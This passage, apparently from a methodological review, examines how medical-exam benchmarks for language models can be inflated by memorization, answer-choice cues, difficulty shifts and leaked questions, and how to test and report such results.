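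The drop persists in models released in 2026. Qwen3.5-122B, the strongest model in the Polish study, scored 89.0% on the English version of the medical examination and 57.0% after Lasik and colleagues replaced the correct answers. They did not test the leading commercial models, such as Claude or GPT-5.

### Losing the help that the choices give

Two of the other alterations in the Polish study apply to questions with several correct statements or answers. One question lists three statements about the complications of chemotherapy and offers these choices:

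- A: 1 and 2
- B: all of them
- C: 1 and 3
- D: only 2
- E: only 3

The answer is A. A candidate who knows that statement 1 is true and statement 3 is false can choose it without knowing anything about statement 2. In the altered version, the model must list the true statements itself, and so has to judge all three correctly. The chance of guessing right falls from one in five to one in eight.

On questions of this kind from the English version of the medical examination, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 83.5% to 63.0%. Lasik and colleagues also removed combined choices such as "answers A and B are correct" and asked for every correct answer, which lowered the model's score from 82.1% to 51.2%. Across these two alterations and the replaced answers, its average over all the examinations fell from 77.3% to 47.0%. The new tasks require more knowledge, so a model with no memory of the questions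 would also lose points.

Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the choices altogether. The twelve models in their question-rebuilding test also answered the same 2,576 questions in their own words, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer matched the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%:

| Model | With choices | Without choices | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
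| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | 53.4% | 31.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |

Every model lost at least 23 points, including those released in summer 2026. On MedQA alone, the mean fell from 88.0% to 59.3%.

Blind guessing explains only about 6 of the 31 points. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four choices on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 82.3% means that it knows 76.4%. Most of the rest of the gain must come from recognizing an answer or ruling out the others. If the models also got every question right with choices that they got right without them, they picked the correct choice on about 64% of the questions that they could not answer unaided.

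Memorization is unlikely to explain the drop, because the wording of the questions did not change. A model that had memorized a question with its answer should still be able to write the answer down. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared questions that a model could rebuild from the choices with questions that it could not. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 62.9% on the first group and from 81.0% to 48.4% on the second. The drop was 7 points smaller on the questions that a model was more likely to have memorized, which is consistent with this reasoning, although those questions may also have been easier.

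Part of the drop may come from shorter reasoning. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question, prompt and output combined, with the answer choices and about 530 without them. MedGemma 27B used only about 180 without the choices, which leaves little room for more than the question and a brief answer. The prompts differed between the two tests, so the token counts do not measure reasoning exactly. But these two models' drops were among the largest, and an equal reasoning allowance would make the comparison fairer.

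### Questions that stop making sense without their choices

Some questions have more than one correct answer once the choices are removed. One of the MedMCQA questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test asks for "the true statement" about a baby molar, but many statements about it are true. The veterinarian who reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 49 and called the other borderline, so the judge seems good at telling whether an answer matches the key. However, a model can still be marked wrong for a correct answer that differs from the key.

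In the Polish study, Lasik and colleagues removed the answer choices only from questions that their filters had identified as answerable without them. Six medical experts reviewed a sample of 1,200 answers and still rejected the question itself in 167 cases (14%), for example because it was unclear or outdated.

A senior physician then examined 71 answers on which one expert had disagreed with the unanimous verdict of seven AI judges. In 20 of these, the model had answered a reasonable reading of the question, but not the one that the original choices implied. The experts accepted 19 of the 20, and the AI judges usually rejected them. Three of the questions had asked for a false statement. Without a list to choose from, the models made up false statements, which was a valid response but did not match the answer key.

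Grading errors can also raise a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which graded the full set, accepted 270 of the 743 answers with valid expert ratings, while the experts accepted 220. According to the physician's review, AI judges tended to miss invented medical terms and errors in unnecessary explanations. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest average of the 21 models on the open questions, 63.1% as graded by DeepSeek. Lasik and colleagues do not report multiple-choice scores for the same questions, so the drop from multiple-choice to open questions is unknown.

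### An invented organ

Another way to rule out memory is to test facts that no training text contains. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex for *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-choice questions from it, 488 in total. The models also translated the questions into French.

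The tested models averaged 63.8%, although they had not seen the textbooks and would be expected to score near 25%. Two physicians, also without the textbooks, each scored 27% on a sample of 100 English questions.

The researchers then gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the answer choices. It picked the right one 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when it also had the question. Nearly half of its advantage over guessing therefore came from the choices alone. The answers it picked did not differ significantly in length from the other choices, but its written reasoning included other cues. In one case it chose the most specific treatment because such answers "are often correct when other choices are generic". Its reasoning also relied on the assumption that an invented autoimmune disease would behave like real ones.

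This result shows that a model can score far above chance on a medical examination without having memorized the questions or knowing the facts. Suppose that a model picks the right choice on 64% of the questions whose answers it does not know. If it scores 90% on an examination, it knows only about 72% of the answers, compared with 87% if it had guessed blindly on the rest.

The effect on a licensing examination is probably smaller. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions, including the wrong choices, and other language models may be good at spotting which choice came from the textbook. Griot and colleagues had two different models write questions to reduce this risk, but both could leave similar traces. Two physicians rated the questions' quality at almost 7 out of 7, so any traces were not obvious to people. Examiners who write national examinations may leave fewer or different cues,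 which this experiment cannot measure. All the tested models except DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024 or earlier.

### Controls that would separate the causes

Of these medical experiments, only the Glianorex test includes human scores on the same unfamiliar items. Bedi and colleagues, Lasik and colleagues, and Nananukul and Kejriwal give none for their altered questions. Doctors would probably also do worse without answer choices, or when the best answer was missing. If doctors lost 15 points on the altered items and a model lost 30, about half of the model's drop would reflect a harder or less clear test.

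*Context Matching is not Reasoning* argues that multiple-choice tests are acceptable for licensing doctors because people can apply what they know consistently. All the large models in the study scored above 60%, the usually quoted USMLE pass mark, but further experiments raised doubts about how well they applied their knowledge. Giving doctors the same altered questions would test that assumption about doctors and show how much of the inconsistency is unique to models.

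Human scores alone cannot isolate memory, because models might depend on the choices more than people do even on questions they have never seen. For that, a researcher needs to make the same alteration to old items and to fresh items, meaning questions first made public after the model was trained. Lost cues, harder tasks and unclear answers should affect both sets about equally, but only the old items can lose points because the alteration interferes with memory:

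effect of memory = (drop on old items) − (drop on fresh items)

Suppose altering the questions lowers a model's score from 90% to 60% on old items and from 86% to 58% on fresh ones. The drops are 30 and 28 points, so the estimated effect of memory is 2 points. This method requires the two sets to be similar in subject, difficulty and style. The alteration must also stop memory from helping, which makes paraphrasing the questions a better choice than replacing the answers.

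Lasik and colleagues' collection covers medical examinations from 2008 to 2026, which provides much of the material for this comparison. But their tables combine all the years, so readers cannot tell whether the drop was smaller on the newest exams. The team concludes from its contamination quiz that leakage does not explain the drops.

A single new examination would be too small to detect a modest effect of memory. Each edition of the Polish medical examination has about 110 questions that can be altered. Suppose the alteration changes whether a model is right on 35% of questions and lowers its overall accuracy by 30 percentage points. With 110 old and 110 new questions, the estimated effect of memory would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. With 400 of each, the margin would still be about 7 points.

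## Testing models on examinations held after their training

Annual examinations give researchers new questions without the expense of writing them. Examiners keep the questions secret until candidates sit the examination, and in many countries then publish them with an official answer key. A model whose training ended before the examination cannot have memorized them. Researchers can compare the model's scores on the new examination and on older ones without rewording any questions.

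By the mixture formula, leaked questions add c × (s − u) to a score, which is the share of items that leaked times the model's extra accuracy on them. Only the old papers can gain these points, so:

score on old papers − score on new paper = c × (s − u)

Subtracting a model's score on an examination held after its reported training cutoff from its score on an older examination gives an estimate of how much leaked questions raised the older score. This estimate is valid only if the two examinations are equally hard, the newer one repeats no old questions, and the model's training ended before the newer examination was held.

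Reused questions make the effect of a leak look smaller. If the examiners took a tenth of the new paper from old ones, the difference between the model's scores on the old and new papers would shrink by about a tenth. If the company had also trained the model on the new paper, the difference could vanish, which would look like evidence that nothing had leaked. If one paper is harder than the other, the estimate of the leak's effect can be too high or too low.

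Medical knowledge also goes out of date. Kasai and colleagues found that the answers to several Japanese exam questions depend on when or where the doctor works. If a new exam covers a law or guideline issued after the model's training, the model may lose points even if it never memorized older questions, and its old scores will look inflated.

### GPT-4 and the 2023 Japanese paper

GPT-4 earned 391 of 495 points (79.0%) on the 2023 paper and 1,944 of 2,485 (78.2%) on the five earlier ones. The 2023 score is 0.8 percentage points higher, so this comparison alone gives no sign that the earlier scores are inflated.

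One new paper leaves a wide margin, though. Treating points as if they were items, with 400 new items and 2,000 old ones, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.790 × 0.210/400 + 0.782 × 0.218/2,000) = 2.2 percentage points

The 95% interval for the old score minus the new one runs from −5.1 to 3.6, so leaked questions could still have added up to about 3.6 points to the old scores. This interval is approximate because some items in the required section count for three points, and allowing for those weights raises the limit to about 4 points. Testing even an unlimited number of old papers would only narrow the margin of error from 4.4 points to 4.0.

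The bigger concern is that the exam's difficulty may vary from year to year. The pass mark for the general section in 2023 was 220 of 295 points, or 74.6%, compared with an average of 70.9% over the previous five years. The ministry does not fix this mark in advance, and according to Obunsha, the share of candidates who passed stayed between 89.0% and 92.1% from 2018 to 2023. A higher pass mark therefore suggests an easier exam, although stronger candidates could also raise it.

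GPT-4 beat the pass marks for the five older general sections by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and the 2023 mark by 0.3. If the pass mark reflects an exam's difficulty, leaked questions may have added about 3 points to the older scores, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 8.5. The data are compatible with no leak, but the margins over the pass marks are less reassuring than the raw scores.

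It is also unclear which exam papers were new to GPT-4. Its stated cutoff at the time, September 2021, would make both the February 2022 and 2023 papers new. If both count as new, GPT-4 scored 79.2% on the new papers and 78.0% on the four old ones. The largest inflation compatible with the data then falls to just over 2 points, before any correction for difficulty.

### Examinations from 2024 to 2026

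In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the next Japanese examination, held in February 2024. They excluded questions with images or several correct choices and kept 275. o1-preview answered 98.2% of them correctly, GPT-4o 92.7% and GPT-4 Turbo 87.3%. The paper states that the examination took place after o1's cutoff, and concludes that the model's strong results are not due merely to memorizing well-known test sets.

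That conclusion is reasonable if the training cutoff is right, but the test cannot measure score inflation because it included no older Japanese papers. All three models scored lower on MedQA (96.0%, 84.4% and 81.4%), but MedQA is a different examination in a different language. The 2024 paper was probably easy, since the pass mark for its general section was 230 of 300.

Three later studies did compare old and new papers:

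- *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* gave four models the Japanese physicians' papers of 2019 and 2025. The researchers ran the test between 8 and 20 August 2025.
- Murakami, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination*, used the licensing examination for clinical laboratory technicians, with 800 items from 2020 to 2023 and 200 from 2025. They ran their tests between July 2024 and October 2025.
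- Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested small open-weight models on Spain's entrance examination for specialist training. They compared 194 questions from the paper of 24 January 2026 with 1,358 from the seven before it.

| Examination | Model | Stated cutoff | Old papers | New paper | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, physicians | GPT-5 | September 2024 | 96.4% | 96.2% | 0.2 |
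| Japan, physicians | Grok 4 | November 2024 | 95.2% | 96.0% | −0.8 |
| Japan, physicians | Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 98.0% | 96.5% | 1.5 |
| Japan, physicians | Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 95.9% | 96.2% | −0.3 |
| Japan, laboratory technicians | GPT-4o | October 2023 | 81.7% | 82.0% | −0.3 |
| Japan, laboratory technicians | GPT-5 | September 2024 | 93.9% | 91.5% | 2.4 |
| Japan, laboratory technicians | Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 92.5% | 90.7% | 1.8 |
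| Spain, specialist training | Gemma 3 27B | Released in 2025 | 75.6% | 76.8% | −1.2 |
| Spain, specialist training | MedGemma 27B | Released in 2025 | 72.9% | 77.8% | −4.9 |
| Spain, specialist training | Qwen3 14B | Released in 2025 | 75.2% | 78.9% | −3.7 |
| Spain, specialist training | Qwen3 8B | Released in 2025 | 61.6% | 65.5% | −3.9 |

None of these differences exceeds its 95% margin of error, which is 2 to 3 points for the physicians' examination, 4 to 6 for the technicians' and 6 to 7 for the Spanish one. Murakami and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not fall materially on unseen questions, but their results are also consistent with GPT-5's scores on the older examinations being inflated by 6 points.

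All four models did better on the new Spanish examination than on the old ones, which suggests that it was easier. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues point out that one new examination is not enough to separate the effect of easier questions from the effect of less memorization. They also compared the models' confidence, which is the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. Memorized answers should come with higher confidence, but the average on the new examination was within 0.003 of the average on the old ones. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because the models' average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.99 even though their accuracy was far lower.

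Brazil's ENAMED, the national examination of medical education, provides new questions but no comparison with old ones. On the 2026 edition, da Silva and colleagues measured the following averages over five runs, with web browsing off:

| Model | Score | Cutoff listed in the Japanese studies |
|---|---|---|
| Charcot | 97.0% | |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | September 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | January 2025 |
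| Claude Opus 4.1 | 91.9% | March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | October 2023 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.9% | |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | November 2024 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 85.7% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.7% | October 2023 |

The top score, from the Brazilian medical system Charcot, is the hardest to interpret. The developer, Voa Health, does not disclose Charcot's training data or whether it retrieves documents while answering, so outsiders cannot tell whether the examination was new to the system.

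### When a paper is really new to a model

A stated cutoff usually describes pre-training, and later stages of training may use newer text. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) tested a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a cutoff of January 2025 on a physics olympiad examination that students sat on 21 July 2025. Google released the model almost seven months later, on 19 February 2026, so the questions could have entered later training in the meantime. The paper concludes that a risk of leakage remains whenever the questions came out before the model.

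Many of the results above are in doubt under that stricter rule. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, seven months after the Japanese examination used to test it. All four models in the 2019 and 2025 comparison came out in July or August 2025, after the ministry had published the new questions and answers on 28 April. Even GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the month after the examination that was treated as new to it.

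Some results come from models that predate the examination. The GPT-4 Turbo version that Nori and colleagues used dates from November 2023, three months before the Japanese candidates sat their paper. Murakami and colleagues tested a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 on a 2025 examination, and developers had released all four models in the Spanish test before January 2026. Five of these cases also include older papers, and in each the model did at least as well on the new one. This is the best evidence against large score inflation, although the models are not the strongest and four of the five comparisons share one Spanish paper.

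It can also be uncertain when the questions became public. Claude Opus 4.1's cutoff of March 2025 falls after the February examination but before the official release in April. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* concludes that none of its models had prior access to the content, but this does not follow for Claude Opus 4.1, because questions and answers can circulate before the ministry publishes them. Kasai and colleagues had the 2023 questions and answers by 31 March of that year. After the February 2026 examination, candidates got their results on 16 March, while the file name of the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's question booklet suggests a release on 24 April, about eleven weeks after the examination. Preparatory schools have a strong incentive to publish their own answers in the meantime.

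Preliminary and unofficial answer keys can also contain errors. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues took answers from CasiMedicos, a site where Spanish doctors explain examination questions, and from an existing dataset. The two sources agreed on 730 of the 773 questions they shared. Thirty of the 43 disagreements came from a single year, which the researchers dropped from their main analyses. Da Silva and colleagues used Brazil's preliminary key, which gave D as the answer to item 77. All ten models chose B, and the examining body later changed the key to B. The correction would raise every score by about one percentage point.

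An alias adds another risk, because the provider can point the same name to a newer model whose training cutoff falls after the examination. For example, when OpenAI moved the cutoff of GPT-4 in ChatGPT to April 2023, the February 2023 Japanese examination no longer fell after the cutoff. Researchers should therefore record the snapshot and its release date as well as the cutoff, and test models released before the examination where they can.

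### Web search during the test

A model with web search can find the answers to an examination it has never trained on. When researchers gave the 2025 Japanese examination to four chat products in August 2025, the official answers had been online for more than three months. The researchers turned off web search in three of the products. Grok had no setting for this, so they typed an instruction not to search.

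Telling a model not to search is weaker protection than turning search off, since the model can fail to follow the instruction. Grok showed no sign of looking up the answers, as it scored lowest of the four models on the new exam paper, by one item. But a few successful searches could not have been detected from its score alone.

Web search is usually easier to control through an API. If a product has a built-in document index, however, the model can retrieve an examination paper from it even with web search turned off. A researcher testing how well a product works with search can leave it on, but then needs to ask the questions before anyone has posted the answers.

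### Using candidates' results to correct for difficulty

Examinations have one great advantage over most test sets: thousands of people have sat the same paper. If candidates also found the new paper harder, a fall in the model's score is less suspicious. With M for the model's score and H for the candidates' average, a simple correction is:

adjusted inflation = (M_old − H_old) − (M_new − H_new)

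Suppose a model scores 90% on the old exam and 86% on the new one, while the candidates' average falls from 77% to 75%. The model's raw drop is 4 points, or 2 after subtracting the candidates' drop.

Results for individual questions allow a finer correction. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* used statistics from a preparatory school to sort questions by the share of candidates who answered them correctly: easy (at least 90%), moderate (70% to 89%) and difficult (below 70%). Easy questions made up 59.5% of the 2025 exam and 50.6% of the 2019 exam, so the 2025 exam was somewhat easier.

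To see what this does to the comparison, one can take a model's accuracy in each group on the new paper and apply the old paper's mix. On the 2025 paper GPT-5 got 97.1% of the easy items right, 95.0% of the moderate ones and 95.2% of the difficult ones. With the 2019 mix, its score would have been:

0.506 × 97.1 + 0.313 × 95.0 + 0.181 × 95.2 = 96.1%

Its old score exceeds this by 0.4 points, up from 0.2 without the correction. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference grows from 1.5 points to 1.7. Grok 4 still scores higher on the new paper than on the old one, but the correction reduces the difference from 0.8 points to 0.3. Claude Opus 4.1's advantage on the new paper disappears. The correction is small here because the models do well on items of every difficulty.

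With each item's exact result, a researcher can use a logistic regression instead of three broad groups:

log-odds that the model is right = α + β × (log-odds that a candidate is right) + δ × (1 if the item is old, 0 if new)

A positive δ means that the model does better on old items than their difficulty for people would predict.

Both methods assume that questions hard for people are also hard for models. This was partly true of GPT-4 in 2023, but the assumption has limits for newer models. García-Hidalgo found a correlation of 0.40 in Spain, well below the 0.63 predicted by a simulation in which people and models shared a single scale of difficulty and the models were uniformly better. Candidates' results can therefore remove only part of the difference between two examination papers.

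The correction also needs data that researchers may not have in time. Kasai and colleagues had candidates' answers for the five older examinations but not for 2023, the year they needed them most. Candidates also change from year to year. *PersianMedQA* reports that models did worse on Iran's residency examinations of 2020 and 2021. It attributes this to harder questions, which examiners reportedly set because students had more time to study during the pandemic. *PersianMedQA* also treats steady accuracy on questions from 2023 and 2024 as strong evidence that nothing had leaked. But if difficulty affects accuracy, easier questions in those years could have hidden a drop.

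A model's score can change considerably from one sitting of an examination to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.8% on Poland's specialist examination in anaesthesiology from autumn 2024 and 93.3% on the one from spring 2025, according to *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*. Part of this rise may be chance, but a researcher with only those two scores could easily mistake a change in the questions for a change in the model's knowledge.

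### Near-perfect scores

Comparing scores on examinations held before and after a model's training becomes less useful as models improve. If a model gets 96% of unseen questions right, leaks can add at most 4 percentage points, even if every old question leaked and the model memorized them all. *JMed48k* reports 98.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97.9% for GPT-5 on the text-only questions from the Japanese physicians' examinations of 2021 to 2025. At that level, any inflation must be small, but two more examinations would be unlikely to reveal it.

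Most questions also stop being useful for comparing models. In García-Hidalgo's test, all twelve configurations correctly answered the same 668 of 828 questions, so only the other 160 can show differences between them.

Some of the few remaining errors may have little to do with medical knowledge. GPT-5 made a total of 29 errors on the 2019 and 2025 Japanese exams. In 12 of them, it picked the correct choice but also picked at least one other, where the question allowed only one. A model could score lower on an exam with more questions that invite this mistake, even if it knew just as much medicine.

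The smaller models in the Spanish test scored between 62% and 76% on the old papers, far enough below the maximum that a substantial leak could have shown up. But a low score from one of them is not evidence of what the developers of the leading closed models trained on.

### Newly written and secret questions

Researchers can avoid waiting for the next examination by writing their own questions, or an examining body can test models on questions that it never publishes. The choice affects the cost, the quality of the questions and who can check the result:

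| Source of items | Cost to researchers | Quality control | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New annual examination | Low | Examiners, then thousands of candidates | Anyone, once the paper is public |
| Questions by researchers | High | The team and any outside reviewers | Anyone if published, otherwise only the team |
| Secret examination items | Low, if the examining body cooperates | Examiners, and candidates if the items have been in use | Only the examining body |

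Writing new questions takes a lot of work, mainly because a useful test needs so many. For a model that gets about 79% right, measuring score inflation to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 700 new questions, nearly two full Japanese examinations, even with an unlimited supply of old ones. A doctor also has to write each question, and preferably others review it. Even when Bedi and colleagues made only simple changes to existing questions, about a third of the results failed a clinician's review.

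Questions in national examinations get closer scrutiny. Nearly 10,000 candidates sat the Japanese paper in 2026, and they have strong reasons to complain about a faulty question. Spain prints ten reserve questions on each paper to replace any that the examining commission annuls. Brazil withdrew one of ENAMED's 100 questions.

New questions can still resemble old ones. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested models on recent mock exams for a finance qualification. The best models scored above 97% on the first level, but the paper could not rule out that memory contributed, because even new questions behind a paywall may have leaked indirectly through paraphrases and discussions.

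Keeping part of a newly written set private makes leakage easier to detect. *First, do NOHARM* trained a small model on some of its public cases. It also put the public cases and their recommended answers into the prompt of Gemini 3.5 Flash and told the model to use them where they applied. Both models did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. This gap is easier to interpret than a gap between two examination years, because the public and private cases come from the same collection. But outsiders have to trust the reported scores on the private cases.

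Tests on secret examination questions require even more trust, as a dispute in China shows. In November 2026 several companies advertised that they had tested their AI models on questions from the licensing examination for doctors of traditional Chinese medicine. On 21 November the centre that runs the examination replied that it had never published or sold past questions or answers, worked with an AI company or evaluated a model, according to the Chinese news report *部分AI大模型经过医考测试？* (澎湃新闻, 2026). The centre added that the "internal question banks" and "reconstructed" questions on the market did not come from it.

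Readers of the advertisements therefore cannot know which questions the companies used, whether the models had trained on those questions, or whether the answers were right. The trade in supposedly reconstructed questions also suggests that examination questions do not stay fully secret, since every candidate remembers some of them. An examining body could run the tests itself and publish the scores, but with a closed model it would have to send its secret questions to the company's servers. It could then reuse them safely only if it trusted the company not to keep them.

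Open-weight models avoid this difficulty. An examining body could store copies of the models before the examination, run them on its own computers on the day candidates sit it, and publish the questions afterwards. The models could not have been trained on the exam paper or looked it up, candidates' results would be available for the same questions, and anyone with suitable hardware could repeat the test.

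## Publishing outputs, settings and questions

A reader who doubts a published examination score can mark the answers again if they were saved. Repeating the test requires the questions and the original model. Testing whether the result holds for another model also requires the questions.

| Aim | What the reader needs | What saved answers contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the scoring | Raw answers, answer key, scoring rules | The material to be marked |
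| Rerun the same model | Questions, prompts, settings and the model itself | A baseline for the new answers |
| Test another model | Questions, prompts, scoring rules | A comparison item by item |

### What the 2023 studies released

Kasai and colleagues posted their questions and answer keys, every model output, and data on the human candidates, including the share who picked each choice from 2018 to 2022. OpenAI has since withdrawn all three models, but researchers can still use the saved outputs to check some results. GPT-4's 2023 pass was judged on only two of the three conditions, because the team had no list of that year's prohibited choices. Anyone who obtains the list can check the third condition by counting those choices in GPT-4's saved answers. Testing whether GPT-4's one-point margin in the general section was luck would require new runs.

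Chen and colleagues released their prompts, the replies of the March and June versions, and their analysis code. Readers cannot tell from the published percentages exactly how many of GPT-4's answers to the American licensing questions went from right to wrong, but they can count these changes in the replies and apply the paired test. Separating drift from ordinary variation would still require repeat runs of one version.

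### What a fuller record contains

Nananukul and Kejriwal kept manifests, which log the exact model identifier, settings, time, number of tokens and cost for each request. They deposited the manifests in a public archive with the prompts, the models' outputs, the judge's verdicts and the grading instructions. Their code rebuilds every table and figure from the stored outputs without contacting any company. They say these outputs, rather than new queries to the same model names, are the reproducible record of their study.

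| Record | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier and the company serving it | One name can cover several snapshots or hosts |
| Settings, including reasoning | They can change the score of the same model |
| Time of each request | It separates answers given before and after an update |
| Full prompt | Small changes in wording can change the answers |
| Raw replies, including refusals and errors | Others can mark them under a different rule |
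| Parser (the program that extracts the answer) | It decides which part of a reply counts |
| Judge model, its instructions and its verdicts | The judge may also change or disappear |

Changing a single verb in a prompt can change a model's output. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes a radiology study in which a model gave substantially different outputs when the researchers asked it to "determine" a category instead of "calculate" it.

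Token counts are worth keeping because without them no one would know that Qwen 3.5 9B used about a tenth as many tokens when it had to answer without choices. The judge's verdicts are also worth keeping, because the judge was Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model that Anthropic can withdraw, and because the judging cost about $105, compared with $60.60 for the multiple-choice answers of twelve models.

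Researchers need to save everything from the first run. Partway through his study of prompt structure, Sarkar added an option to save raw outputs, so he has them for only 20 of the 22 prompts he measured from his main corpus of 83. One model returned nothing in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar suspects his program's time limit caused this, but the service withdrew the model before he could check.

He re-examined seven of his own claims and assumptions using the outputs he had saved, without taking new measurements, and only one remained strongly supported. Some models had answered the same prompt in more than one round of testing, so he had to choose which result to use. A second, equally defensible rule for choosing changed the figures for four of the eight models and moved the overall result by 7 percentage points.

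### Rescoring saved answers

Nananukul and Kejriwal's check of their answer keys shows how rescoring works. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 125 of the 3,076 questions as having a wrong, outdated or disputable key. The researchers removed these questions and recalculated the scores from the saved answers. Two DeepSeek models had been exactly level, and the published percentages imply these counts:

| Questions marked correct | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
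|---|---|---|
| All 3,076 | 2,671 (86.83%) | 2,671 (86.83%) |
| The 125 flagged questions | 19 | 28 |
| The other 2,951 | 2,652 (89.87%) | 2,643 (89.56%) |

V4 Flash moved ahead by nine questions, or 0.3 points, too few to rank the two. Every model's score rose by two to three points, but much of that rise was inevitable. All twelve models had missed 65 of the 125 questions, and removing those alone would raise both DeepSeek scores by 1.9 points, whether or not the answer keys were wrong. A fair correction would examine the questions models got right as thoroughly as the ones they got wrong.

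Correcting an answer key can also change the score gap between models. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), which examines tests of how models apply written policies, revised 27 reference answers and rescored the same replies. The gap between Haiku and Gemma shrank from 14 cases to 4, although their order stayed the same.

A faulty parser can distort scores more than a faulty answer key. In the mathematics test by Enda and colleagues, accepting the last number in GLM-5.1's replies without a boxed answer would raise its score from 43% to 89%, close to the scores of the other two models. The same rule has to apply to every model, since the last number in a reply is not always the answer.

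The order of the answer and the reasoning in a reply can also affect its score. When Chen and colleagues asked whether a number was prime, the March version of GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the opposite conclusion. They counted the opening answer, so they marked such replies wrong. The June version reasoned first, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Readers with the saved replies can mark the final conclusions instead and see how much of that rise remains.

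Some researchers fix a scoring problem by rerunning the test, which makes the result harder to interpret. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, initially required an exact match and rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key had "entire_limb". The researchers added a list of options to the affected questions and reran every model. When models answered without the policy text, their scores rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points, but the options may also have made the questions easier. Rescoring the old replies with a more tolerant rule would have isolated the effect of the marking error.

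Studies also differ in how they treat missing answers:

- *JMed48k* counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong, so that every model has the same number of questions. When the researchers removed the images, GPT-5 models sometimes returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing. These replies also counted as wrong, though a doctor might consider them the best response.
- Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, discarded refusals and asked the question again in a new session.
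- The official scoring program for ConditionalQA, one of the datasets in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, leaves out questions with no recorded answer. Counting them as zero lowered the scores of two models.

Suppose a model gets 360 of 400 questions right and refuses to answer 10. Its score is 90.0% if refusals count as wrong and 92.3% if the researcher leaves them out. Readers can calculate both figures if the researcher publishes the refusals.

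### What saved answers cannot do

Researchers cannot use saved answers to recreate a withdrawn model or learn how it would have responded to a different prompt. For example, they cannot tell from Chen and colleagues' files whether another instruction would have made the June version of GPT-4 reason at greater length on the medical questions.

Published outputs and settings also cannot prove which model answered. The identifier in a manifest is a name the company supplies, and none of the nine companies in the Silent Updates Scorecard lets outsiders verify it. Nananukul and Kejriwal reached twelve of their fourteen models through the gateway OpenRouter, so their requests passed through a second company. A researcher could also edit the file or publish only the best of several runs. Publishing a content hash of the file on the day of the test would let readers check that nobody had changed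 it since, but not that its contents were genuine.

Saved answers do not reveal the training data either. A reply that reproduces distinctive text from an examination is evidence of exposure, but a list of letters such as "c, a, e" contains no such text. The recorded reply may also be incomplete. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests models on medical physics calculations, released the models' visible responses to one set of questions but not their reasoning.

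### Letting people check the questions without leaking them

A file that puts each question next to its answer is the most convenient kind for readers to use and for models to learn from. Kasai and colleagues published such a collection, which made their work easy to check but made the same exams riskier to use for testing later models.

Researchers can avoid publishing another copy of a public examination by releasing the item numbers, the models' answers and a program that downloads the questions and answer key from the official site. This works only while the official files stay online. Researchers also have to delete any text in which a model repeats a question, which removes part of the raw record.

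Withholding only the answer key offers little protection if the questions are public. A majority vote of twelve models matched the key on 93.9% of Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedQA questions, so anyone with those models' published answer letters could reconstruct most of the key.

Copyright sometimes prevents researchers from publishing the questions they used, and an open licence on a study's outputs does not cover questions that belong to someone else. Nananukul and Kejriwal released the questions that all twelve models missed, but identified the five from MedBullets only by number because they had no right to redistribute the text. Readers who want to check those five have to get them from another source.

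Providing questions on request is a compromise between publishing them and withholding them. The board that runs Korea's licensing examination for doctors of traditional Korean medicine provides the questions and answers to people who ask. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the January 2022 examination, and it scored 66.2% with their best method, above the pass mark of 60%. They could not find any of the questions on the web and took this to suggest that the model had not trained on them directly. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a web search can miss copies in closed forums or paid question banks. Other teams can still request the same examination and check the result.

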